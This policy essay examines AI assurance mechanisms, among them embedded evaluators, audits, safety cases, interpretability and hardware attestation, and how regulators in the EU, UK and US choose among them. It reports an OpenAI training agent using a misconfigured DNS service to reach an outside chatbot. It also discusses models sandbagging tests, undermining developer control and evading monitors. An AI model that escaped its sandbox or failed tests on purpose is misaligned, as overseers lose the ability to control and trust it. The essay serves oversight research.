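Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and compared them with the supervisors who work inside banks. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had started by October 15. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members received company equipment and workspace. Boero (2026) explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require them to remove certain sensitive information.

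The first result, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out three weeks after the announcement and examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that evidence was removed, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

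Anthropic's reason for keeping the evidence confidential is plausible, and faster rivals could be a safety problem as well as a commercial one. Accountants don't publish their working papers either, but an audit regulator can inspect them. Here, the public has only METR's word that the hidden evidence supports its conclusions. METR also acknowledged that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second expert reader would be especially useful.

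OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. They work on site within an agreed scope, under rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. They publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Two of the four have described their projects in some detail. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of whether OpenAI's own alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. The review examines the test developers' methods rather than the models, so it could help a regulator decide how much to trust future results from OpenAI. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a project in which six people will spend four months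 looking for signs that models try to undermine their developer's control. They will examine training, tests and internal use, and assess whether a model's written reasoning would reveal such an attempt.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of that. Mowshowitz reaches a similar conclusion in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), though he considers the four partners credible and their projects valuable. He also accepts that OpenAI may well have met the much weaker terms of the White House accord.

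EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (December 4, 2026) reported that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's project, which could leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect such behavior. Apollo had insisted on the right to explain such limits publicly, without which readers might have mistaken an inconclusive result for a reassuring one.

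### The fear of capture

Edwards's warning about cultural capture and Bak-Coleman's about evaluators who hope to be invited back both apply directly to assessors who work beside a company's staff. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away.

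The evidence for the first charge is METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that under accountants' rules METR would probably have to recuse itself. The comparison with bank supervisors is also weaker than Amodei made it sound, because a bank supervisor works for the government and a bank cannot end the arrangement if it dislikes the findings.

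Defenders can reply that the people who understand frontier models well enough to assess them mostly know each other, and that a stranger with no access would find much less. METR and Apollo have also publicly disclosed limits that their hosts would probably have preferred not to discuss. These disclosures are modest evidence against capture, but they don't show that either organization would publish a finding that could cost its host billions of dollars, because neither has yet had to.

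The reply does not address Gyges' third charge, which is the most important one for a regulator. A company can narrow a voluntary arrangement or decline to renew it just when the assessors find something serious. Publicity makes this embarrassing but does not prevent it. A legal right of access would, and Illinois will provide part of one in 2028, though the company will still choose who uses it.

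### The EU's audits of large platforms

The nearest working precedent is the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. Every platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit each year. The auditor judges whether the platform met its duties, which include assessing and reducing risks to society, and gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the auditor recommends changes, the platform has a month to adopt them or explain why it won't.

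| | Illinois SB 315 | White House accord | DSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Binding, with audits from 2028 | Voluntary | Binding, with first public reports in 2024 |
| Who chooses the auditor | The developer | The company | The platform |
| Independence | No financial interest in each other, no payment by result | No definition | No payment by result, limits on related consulting, at most ten years in a row |
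| Who gets the full report | The company | The accord does not settle this | The European Commission and a national regulator |
| Maximum fine | $1 million, then $3 million | None | 6% of worldwide yearly turnover |

The DSA is stronger than the Illinois law in most of these respects. The most useful difference is that a platform may remove confidential material from the public version of its report but must send regulators the complete version.

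The evidence on the quality of DSA audits is mixed. Large accountancy firms did most of the first round, and their reports included negative findings, so the audits were not a formality. But many of the duties are vague, and auditors often had to rely on the platforms' own definitions of compliance. In several reports, the auditors declined to reach a conclusion on matters the Commission was already investigating, where a second opinion would have been most valuable. No published study appears to have repeated a sample of the audits with a different team, so nobody knows how often they are wrong.

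The Commission has not treated the audits as a substitute for its own investigations. In December 2025 it fined the social network X €120 million under the DSA, after an investigation it opened almost a year before the first audit reports came out.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

In all three arrangements in the table, the company chooses its own auditor. The best evidence on whether that matters comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial with 473 of these factories.

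About half of the factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers and the state regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent independent engineers to repeat a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in chimney smoke. The repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Even if every reported violation was real, 52 of every 93 factories that passed should have failed, so a regulator who relied on a pass would have been wrong more than half the time.

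Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. The factories responded by cutting their emissions by about 0.2 standard deviations. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, so the problem was their incentives rather than their skill.

The trial has clear limits as a guide to AI audits. A second engineer can repeat a chimney reading and check it against a legal limit. Much of a frontier audit is judgement about whether a company's precautions are good enough, so an auditor's leniency is harder to detect and to distinguish from honest disagreement. Gujarat also had hundreds of factories and a pool of auditors who could do the same job. Frontier AI has a handful of developers and a few specialised audit teams, so random assignment could send biologists to examine a company's network security.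 The trial also changed several things at once, so regulators cannot tell from it which change had the most effect.

Central payment and rechecks would transfer to AI audits more easily than random assignment. Illinois already plans to charge large developers fees to cover the cost of administering its law. It could collect the audit fee the same way and pay the auditor itself, although the legislature would have to amend the Act. It could also have a second team repeat part of each audit. Where random assignment isn't practical, the state could choose the auditor from a short list of qualified firms, which would at least stop a company from picking the most lenient one.

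### Who will do the audits

Audits would not require a huge number of people. If ten developers each needed an audit that took six people four months, the total would be 240 person-months, or 20 people working full time for a year. Keeping six people inside each company permanently, as METR does at Anthropic, would take 60 people.

Finding even 20 suitable auditors could be hard, because they need to understand frontier models and have no stake in the companies that build them. METR already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, which helps it compare the two but leaves fewer qualified outsiders to check METR's own work. Long cooling-off periods would make auditors more independent but shrink the pool of candidates further.

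Large consultancies have far more staff but bring their own conflicts of interest. Anthropic also uses Accenture as an evaluator, and in December 2025 the two companies announced a partnership to sell AI services to businesses. It is unclear whether Illinois would count such a partnership as a financial interest. The state's attorney general should settle this before 2028, since most of the big firms' eligibility could depend on it.

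Regulators could start with AEF-1, an evaluator standard that sets minimum conditions for the independence, access and transparency of an outside evaluation. They could use it to reject an assessment whose conclusions the company controlled. But the standard does not cover the quality of the work, so a careless evaluator could satisfy it. Bak-Coleman also criticised it for not covering evaluators' recent jobs and past consulting. Evaluators wrote the standard themselves, through the AI Evaluator Forum, and have an interest in setting conditions they can already meet.

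Brundage and colleagues model their proposed oversight body, which could withdraw an auditor's credential, on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. It would be a nonprofit that could move faster than a government agency, but the government would have final approval of its standards. Brundage and colleagues also suggest tiered accreditation with separate endorsements for specialities, so that a firm could qualify to audit security without needing expertise in biology.

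Inspections by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) show why auditors of frontier developers would need a similar overseer. In 2024, the PCAOB reported that in about 46% of the audits it had inspected in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The share among all audits is probably lower, because the PCAOB picks many audits that look risky. But the accounting firms had decades of experience and detailed standards, which frontier auditors lack.

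An oversight body could also solve the problem with METR's redacted report by having its inspectors read the evidence that Anthropic removed and say publicly whether it supports the conclusions, without revealing anything to a competitor. Brundage and colleagues would give an oversight body the unredacted reports and the power to inspect the audit itself at AAL-3, but there is no obvious reason to wait for that level.

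### How far regulators can rely on them

Outside assessors already produce better information than a regulator can get from a company's published documents, and a regulator should ask for their full reports. From 2028, the Illinois audit could also show that a company followed its framework. To rely on that, the state needs the unredacted report and a second team to recheck a sample, because Gujarat's auditors were also formally independent and were still unreliable.

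Regulators cannot yet rely on an audit to approve a release. There is no settled method or pass mark, and nobody has compared the conclusions of two teams that audited the same developer separately. METR and OpenAI's other assessors could begin to provide that comparison if OpenAI let two of them examine the same question independently. Regulators can, however, act on a serious finding. If an auditor discovers that a company skipped a test it had promised to run, the regulator can verify that from the records and has good grounds to delay the release until the company runs the test.

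## Safety cases and technical verification

An auditor who confirms that a developer ran every test it promised still has to work out whether the results show that the model is safe. A safety case sets out that reasoning. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines it as an organised, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for its intended setting. The developer normally writes it, breaking a top claim into sub-claims and giving the evidence for each, along with any known doubts.

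### A short safety case

Suppose a developer claims that its new model would not give a small criminal gang much help in breaking into a hospital's network and locking the patient records. The developer first sets the scope (which version of the model, with which tools, for which users) and the objective, which is the level of risk it will accept as safe. In this example, the objective is that the model succeeds in fewer than about 5% of simulated attacks.

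| Sub-claim | Evidence | Stated doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The simulation covers the steps a gang would need help with | Reports on 40 past attacks on hospitals | Gangs may invent new methods |
| The model fails the simulated attack | No success in 60 attempts | A real hospital may be easier to break into than the copy |
| The testers got the model's best performance | Two weeks of prompting, with hacking tools and without safeguards | The model may have failed on purpose |
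| The released model is the one they tested | Matching digital fingerprints of the weights | The developer may add new tools later |

The top claim depends on all four sub-claims. Suppose a reviewer finds that the testers used only one plain prompt and no hacking tools. The 60 failures then show only that the model fails when testers don't try very hard. If an outside team with better tools succeeds nine times in 60, the top claim is false, even though the simulation was realistic and the fingerprints match.

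A reviewer who is 95% confident in each of four independent sub-claims should be about 81% confident that all four are true (0.95⁴). If confidence in one of them, the testers' effort, drops to 60%, the total falls to about 51%, and more evidence for the other three could not raise it above 60%. Real sub-claims are rarely independent and the percentages would be guesses, but a reviewer should still spend most of the time on the weakest sub-claim.

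This kind of argument, that a model is unable to do something, is also becoming harder to make. OpenAI could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra, so a safety case for that model would have to rest on its safeguards. If a model might itself try to cause harm, the developer could argue that monitoring and restrictions would stop it, an approach researchers call control. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* notes that a structure for a control safety case exists, but that nobody has demonstrated such a case.

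### Who uses and reviews them

The UK AI Security Institute has mainly worked on how to write safety cases. Its researchers and outside co-authors have published a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous cyber capabilities, and a sketch of a safety case based on AI control. Both could save developers time, but neither is a finished case for a real model.

OpenAI is trying to build safety cases into its own process. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and feedback). It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate safeguards for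 research, use by staff and public release. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026) says a model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

The September guidelines also set out who reviews the safety case. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report from the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, a colleague looks for flaws in the case and writes a dissent report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. This is stricter than OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of 2025, under which an internal advisory group makes recommendations that the company's leadership can reject. The board's Safety and Security Committee can see the new safety cases, and auditors are supposed to get enough access to check them, but everyone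 who can veto a run works for OpenAI.

The guidelines commit OpenAI to publishing what it learns from serious incidents, but not the safety cases themselves. No developer appears to have published a complete, unredacted safety case for a frontier model. The closest may be Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 would sabotage its users or developer. Anthropic published it alongside a review by METR, which agreed with the overall conclusion but not with all of the reasoning. The report and review together are much more useful to a regulator than the developer's argument alone.

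An incident in September shows why a safety case should keep its sub-claims separate. An OpenAI agent in training exploited a badly configured DNS service, which translates internet names into addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring caught this within 15 minutes and that a person started checking three minutes later, but that the job was stopped only after two and a half hours. The claim that the agent had no internet access was false, the claim that monitors would notice a breach was true, and the claim that staff would stop it quickly looks weak.

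OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added two independent layers of blocking. Its new control system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Jobs also now stop automatically when internet access is detected. This change is more important because most of the delay in September came after someone had started investigating.

### Arguing towards a fixed conclusion

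Other industries have used safety cases for decades. In Britain, the operator of a nuclear plant must have one, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation can withhold permission if it is not satisfied. The regulator's assessment of the EPR reactor design took more than five years, ending in 2012. Nuclear engineers also have long records of how often pumps and valves fail. A frontier developer has no comparable records for its newest model and may replace that model within months, so it cannot wait five years for an assessment.

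The best-known failure of a safety case involved a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod, and the Ministry of Defence had accepted it. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. Instead, the people involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and treated the work largely as paperwork. More than 40% of the hazards were still open when BAE handed the case over.

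Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has criticised safety cases because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. She argues that they should look for ways it could be unsafe. She also pointed out in 2011 that most published work on safety cases explained how to write them, and that there was little evidence on whether they worked.

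A developer has a strong reason to argue towards a fixed conclusion when a product launch depends on it. OpenAI's dissent report is a sensible response, but it depends on the dissenter feeling free to object. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni argue that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. The letter gives only their side of a disputed event. Even so, a regulator should not depend on an employee to write the strongest case against their employer's next model.

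The regulator could instead choose an outside reviewer and pay them to argue that the model is unsafe. It could also plant an error in some practice safety cases, such as a test run on the wrong version of a model, and count how many reviewers notice. Safety cases are already worth requesting as information, because they show a regulator which evidence the developer's conclusion depends on. They could support a decision to release a model only once the regulator has set the objective itself and knows how often reviewers miss a serious flaw.

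### Reading a model's internal activity

Many arguments about control rely on reading a model's written reasoning, and this method is becoming less dependable. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

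Interpretability researchers try to translate the numbers that each layer of a model produces into something a person can read. For example, when asked how many legs a web-spinning animal has, a model may represent "spider" internally but write only "eight". Anthropic's Jacobian lens is a tool for reading out such concepts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that discards the noisiest data and more reliably finds the intermediate concepts a model uses. They present it as preliminary work, and their public demonstration uses an open model with 27 billion parameters.

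A 2025 experiment at Anthropic, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, came closer to what a regulator needs. Researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only query the model failed. This is good evidence that access to the weights and training data helps auditors, but weaker evidence that interpretability does, because the successful teams could also search the training data and the experiment covered only one planted fault.

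Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Anthropic's team has also moved away from trying to explain models completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) describes a similar, earlier change by Google DeepMind's interpretability team. Regulators should therefore not expect a full account of how a frontier model works soon, and should treat these tools like any other fallible test.

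Even a low error rate can be a problem when harmful actions are rare. Suppose a developer's agents take 10 million actions a day, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor that catches 95% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others would raise 95 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones. This number might be manageable if another system sorted the alarms, but a flag on its own would prove very little. The monitor would also miss five harmful actions a day, so the absence of a flag would not prove much either.

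As with behaviour tests, a regulator would need to know how often these tools miss planted faults. It would also need to know whether the developer had used the tools' readings in training, because training on them could teach a model to look harmless to the tools while still misbehaving. Outside assessors would need access to the model's internal activity, which ordinary customers don't get. OpenAI has included Goodfire, an interpretability company, among its four embedded assessors, so outsiders may soon have more to report.

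### Proving which model a company trained or deployed

Hardware and cryptographic records address narrower questions, such as whether the released model is the one the testers examined. A hash function turns a model's weights into a short fingerprint that changes if even one weight changes. The regulator could keep the fingerprint of the tested model. Later, in a process called attestation, a chip in the company's data centre could take a fingerprint of what it has loaded and sign the result with a secret key built into the hardware.

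Parts of this are already in commercial use. Nvidia has sold AI chips that support attestation since the H100 generation, and Apple uses a related system for its cloud AI service. An iPhone sends data to Apple's servers only if the servers can prove they are running software that Apple has made available for inspection. But a regulator would be checking a company that may have physical control of the chips. In October 2025, academic researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract keys from Intel and AMD processors, and showed that an attacker could use the keys to forge attestations, including for systems with Nvidia chips. A regulator that suspected deliberate deception would therefore also need to inspect the hardware and the building.

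Cryptographic proofs don't require trusting the chip. The company publishes a fingerprint of its model and then proves mathematically that a particular output came from that model, without revealing the weights. In 2024, a method called zkLLM produced such a proof for a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. That is far too slow for every request, but a regulator could check a sample. If a company secretly used a different model for 1% of requests, checking 300 random requests would expose it 95% of the time. At 15 minutes each, the proofs would take 75 hours of computing, and probably much longer for a frontier model. The company would have to commit to its answers before learning which requests the regulator had picked. Otherwise, it could rerun those requests on the right model. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page lists progress on "provable inference" among the team's projects,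 so at least one developer is working on the problem.

Proving how a company trained a model is much harder. Kaizen, another method from 2024, took about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for an image model with 10 million parameters. Frontier models are probably at least tens of thousands of times larger and need a huge number of steps. More practically, the developer could save copies of the model during training, and an inspector could rerun a few randomly chosen stretches and compare the results with the saved copies.

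Computing records could also reveal training that a developer had not declared. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second. Over 90 days they could do about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. If the developer's declared work accounted for only two-thirds of that, the rest would be enough to train another model above California's threshold of 10²⁶. This check works only if the regulator knows about all the chips, including those the developer rents from other companies or in other countries.

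Brundage and colleagues conclude that the two highest AI Assurance Levels, which would need such methods, are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and recommend that leading companies start pilots. Regulators could start with a much simpler measure, requiring developers to deposit a fingerprint of every model they test and a daily fingerprint of their safety logs. Each day's fingerprint would incorporate the previous one, so any later change to an old entry, such as a company rewriting its records after an incident, would show up. This would cost very little, though it would not detect an entry that was false or missing from the start.

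## How regulators decide which mechanisms to rely on first

Regulators can't require every mechanism at once, so they have to choose which to require first. Governments have published criteria for this choice, mostly written for ordinary products before modern AI existed. The criteria base the strictness of a check on risk and cost, but mostly leave out whether the check works. Politics also shaped recent choices in the EU, the UK and the US states, and the official reasons explain some of those choices much better than others.

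### Criteria for ordinary products

When EU legislators regulate a product, they pick from a menu of assessment procedures, called modules, which the European Union describes as running "from the least to the most stringent". At the mild end, the manufacturer checks itself. At the strict end, a notified body does much of the work. Article 4 of the European Union's *Decision No 768/2008/EC* (2008) sets four criteria for choosing:

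- the module suits the type of product
- its strictness corresponds to the type and degree of risk
- if an outside check is compulsory, the manufacturer needs a choice between quality assurance and product certification
- the module is not too burdensome for the risks involved

The third criterion transfers badly to AI. If a factory makes identical coffee pots, a good quality system is decent evidence that each pot is safe, so it matters little whether a notified body examines the quality system or the pots. But a vendor with an excellent quality system can still sell a hiring tool that ranks older applicants lower. The AI Act sensibly avoids this choice by requiring a notified body working under Annex VII to examine both.

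Guidance from the European Commission adds that legislators should consider how complex the design is and how large the manufacturers are. Although size is a reasonable guide to what a company can afford, it doesn't reliably indicate how much harm its product could do, since a vendor with ten staff could sell a tool that rejects a million applicants.

The US equivalent is the Office of Management and Budget's *Circular A-119*. Its 2016 revision gives federal agencies nine factors to consider, including the purpose of the rule, the industry's history of compliance, existing private checks, and how visible the process is to the public. The circular expresses no preference between a supplier's own declaration and third-party certification. Its central factor is how confident the agency needs to be that it has met its objective, given the risk of non-compliance and the cost of proving compliance.

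Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *Conformity Assessment Considerations for Federal Agencies*, call this level of confidence the "confidence point". They describe it as an estimate rather than a calculated number, and suggest questions for arriving at it, such as whether the industry has a record of breaking the rules, whether the fear of lawsuits or penalties would deter companies from selling bad products, and how likely a recall is. The answers help an agency decide how rigorous the check should be and whether the company, its customer or an outsider should carry it out.

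The question about recalls is especially useful for AI. If a regulator can quickly remove a bad product, it can accept a weaker check before sale. The hiring tool's vendor could switch off a faulty version within hours, although that would not help applicants employers had already rejected. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall them, so regulators have good reason to demand a stricter check before publication.

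### The number the criteria need

Suppose a regulator is deciding whether to require outside reviews of hiring tools. There are 100 vendors, and 30 of their tools discriminate unlawfully, each causing €500,000 of harm a year. A yearly review costs €50,000 per vendor, or €5 million in total.

If vendors fix the bad tools that the reviews catch, the reviews are worth the money at any catch rate above 33%. A 60% catch rate would prevent €9 million of harm a year, while a 30% rate would prevent €4.5 million. A regulator could get a fair estimate of the price by asking a few assessors, but the catch rate is unknown for almost every AI assurance mechanism.

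In the US guidance, Carnahan and Phelps come closest to asking for evidence that a test works. They want agencies to ask whether science-based methods exist for determining conformity, and to examine how well the tests work before using another programme's results. The EU's four criteria include nothing equivalent. They work well enough for electrical goods, because engineers settled on reliable tests long ago, but a legislator could follow all four and still choose an AI check that misses most violations.

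### Self-assessment "in an initial phase"

The AI Act lets most vendors of high-risk systems assess their own systems. *Recital 125*, as published by the European Commission, calls outside assessment of these systems important but limits it "at least in an initial phase" because of the current experience of product safety certifiers and the different nature of the risks. Among uses outside regulated products, biometric systems are the only exception to self-assessment.

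This argument about readiness is fairly good, because a certifier that has spent decades testing lifts does not necessarily know how to test a hiring tool for bias. But certifiers gain experience by doing reviews, and they get little of it under a law that sends them few AI systems outside biometrics and regulated products.

Article 43 of the Act lets the Commission extend notified-body review to hiring and the other listed uses, which vendors will at first assess themselves. Before doing so, the Commission must consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity, which is close to what a readiness test should cover. However, vendors' duties begin only in December 2027, so the Commission will have no record of self-assessment to judge until 2028 at the earliest. It will also need someone to recheck a sample of self-assessed systems, since vendors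 are unlikely to report that their own assessments were wrong.

For AI inside regulated products, the Act borrows procedures from the laws that already cover those products. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues argue in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that the resulting risk classification takes too little account of AI-specific risks. Legislators wrote those laws mainly with dangers such as mechanical failure in mind, so a product that poses little mechanical danger may get a light check even if its software is the riskiest part.

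### The UK's choice to build a profession first

In its September 2025 roadmap, the UK government compared three ways to improve third-party AI assurance: certifying or registering the people who do it, certifying their methods, or accrediting their firms. It chose to start with the people and left certification of AI products out of scope.

It argued against certifying methods because many of the relevant standards are new and few firms have adopted them, and because assessors often tailor their work to each client. It also cited cybersecurity, where certification under an international scheme called the Common Criteria took six months to a year on average, and many firms opted out because of the cost. A certified method would also be harder to update as practice improved. Accrediting assurance firms would present a similar problem, because their services vary too much for one set of requirements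 to fit them all.

The government called auditing "relatively mature" compared with other parts of the assurance market, and suggested it as a starting point for professional certification. The roadmap gives no figures for how often AI auditors agree or what they miss, and research the government commissioned from the Alan Turing Institute found no clear route into the job. Firms were training auditors themselves, partly because outside courses had little practical use. "Mature" here seems to mean that AI auditing is a recognisable line of work, not that the audits have been shown to be accurate.

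The government also considered factors other than maturity. The roadmap is partly an industrial policy, and it predicts that the UK assurance market could grow from about £1 billion in 2024 to more than £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removes barriers to AI adoption. The government said it was giving priority to areas where its own actions would have the most effect. Convening a consortium needs no legislation and imposes no duty on any AI company, so it was an easy first step as well as a defensible one.

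Keir Starmer's government, which published the roadmap, has since left office, but the work has continued. The consortium launched on June 9, 2026, and Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026) describes it as a partnership with BCS. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), the consortium's first-year tasks are those in the roadmap, including mapping the information assessors need from clients.

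The National Physical Laboratory's new Centre for AI Measurement, which is part of the £11 million innovation fund, opened a call for evidence in September to decide which testing problems to tackle first (Crick, 2026, *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*). Because the laboratory is the UK's national authority on measurement, this may do more for the missing technical standards than a code of ethics would.

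The new government also has its own priorities. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), issued jointly with Andy Burnham, Leung also becomes security adviser to an AI Taskforce. This second appointment suggests an interest in the security of advanced AI, but it does not show whether ministers still agree that a profession should come before certification and accreditation.

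### How the EU moved its deadlines

The EU AI Act's high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring, and a year later for AI in regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to late standards and guidance and to delays in setting up national authorities. Legislators argue in it that keeping the original dates would have raised companies' costs more than was justified.

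The Commission had first proposed that the duties for listed uses start six months after it confirmed that standards or other support tools were available, and the duties for AI in products 12 months after, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Niestadt, 2026). Even if the tools were not ready, the duties would have started by December 2, 2027 for listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in products at the latest.

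Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, turned those backstops into fixed dates. Inside Privacy's *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes this to a shared concern that companies would not know when the rules began. For the hiring tool, the two versions compare as follows:

| Commission confirms the tools are ready | Start under the proposal | Start under the adopted law |
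|---|---|---|
| January 15, 2027 | July 15, 2027 | December 2, 2027 |
| June 2, 2027 | December 2, 2027 | December 2, 2027 |
| March 1, 2028 | December 2, 2027 | December 2, 2027 |

So the condition could only have made the duties start before the backstop date. If the risk management standard arrives in late summer 2027, as its predecessor's pace suggests, a Commission that waited for it would have missed the June cut-off. The duties would then have started on the same date under both versions, so legislators gave up little by choosing a fixed date.

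Neither version guarantees readiness. The adopted regulation's recitals call on the Commission to have the support measures in place "in due time", but the duties start even if it doesn't. In this debate, "ready" meant that companies would have the tools to comply, and nobody proposed waiting for evidence that self-assessment catches discriminatory hiring tools.

The amendments also include a temporary measure to address the shortage of assessors. Notified bodies approved under certain product laws may assess AI in those products for 18 months from July 27, 2026, if they meet some conditions. This period ends in January 2028, about six months before the product duties begin. The measure could help manufacturers that seek an assessment early, but the rest will need a body designated under the AI Act.

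### Where readiness stops explaining the EU's choice

Late standards were a real problem, but they explain only part of the package. The Commission estimated that its proposed changes to the Act would save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs. Niestadt reports that more than half of this, €222.75 million, would come from loosening companies' duty to train staff who work with AI. The new timeline for high-risk rules would account for between €68 million and €204 million.

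The Commission also wanted to stop requiring vendors to register systems they had judged exempt from the high-risk rules. Registration needs no technical standard or notified body, so the reason for removing it cannot be that it is immature, though it could be to save companies money. Parliament and the Council kept the duty in a simpler form after the EU's data protection authorities and civil society groups objected to losing it. That was a good decision, because a register is one of the few ways regulators can find vendors that have wrongly exempted themselves.

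Interest groups disagreed about the timetable. SMEunited, which represents small businesses, wanted the dates tied to standards. Two telecoms associations asked for a full year after the standards were in place. The technology association CCIA Europe asked for the two fixed dates that became law. Those dates were already in the proposal as backstops, so their adoption is weak evidence of CCIA Europe's influence. The consumer organisation BEUC objected to the delay.

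The Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment because it considered the changes technical. Legislators therefore had an official estimate of what a later start would save businesses, but probably no comparable estimate of the harm that unchecked systems might do in the 16 extra months. Some members were evidently uneasy, as the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records 174 abstentions in the final vote, more than a quarter of those who took part.

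### Publishing, reporting, then auditing

US states appear to have started with disclosure and added audits later. California has required frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents since January 2026. New York will require much the same from January 2027, with a shorter deadline for incident reports, and Illinois adds audits from 2028. This order is practical because the Illinois auditor checks whether a company followed its own framework, so the company has to write one first.

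No one planned this sequence across the three states, however. The Carnegie report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues says that SB 53 inspired the frameworks in New York and Illinois, so the later legislatures were extending a model they could already see. And the dates for audits have moved in a way that readiness alone cannot explain:

| Bill | Audits would start | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | 2026 | The governor vetoed the bill |
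| California SB 53, earlier draft (2025) | 2030 | The legislature removed the audits |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | 2028 | Became law |

New York also dropped an audit duty from its bill. California's official reason for the 2030 date was that auditors needed time to meet the demand. That could explain delaying the duty, but it doesn't explain deleting it, since a 2030 start would already have given auditors more than four years. It is also hard to believe that auditors' readiness fell enough between 2024 and 2025 to justify a four-year delay. California's legislators may have realised that their first date was unrealistic, but they seem at least as likely to have wanted to avoid another veto.

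Illinois then chose a date two years earlier than California's draft, for roughly the same companies and the same small pool of auditors. Its legislators may have judged the market more favourably after another year, or they may simply have had more votes, so regulators elsewhere should not cite 2028 as an expert estimate of when frontier audits will be reliable.

### Trying it first in Singapore

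In Singapore, a trial has come before any rule. In February 2025, its AI Verify Foundation launched a Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired assurance providers with organisations using generative AI applications. According to the UK government, the pilot aimed to help codify emerging norms for testing such applications. It covers applications in use rather than models alone, so tests can take account of the setting. For example, a hospital's chatbot and a bank's chatbot may run on the same model but need very different tests.

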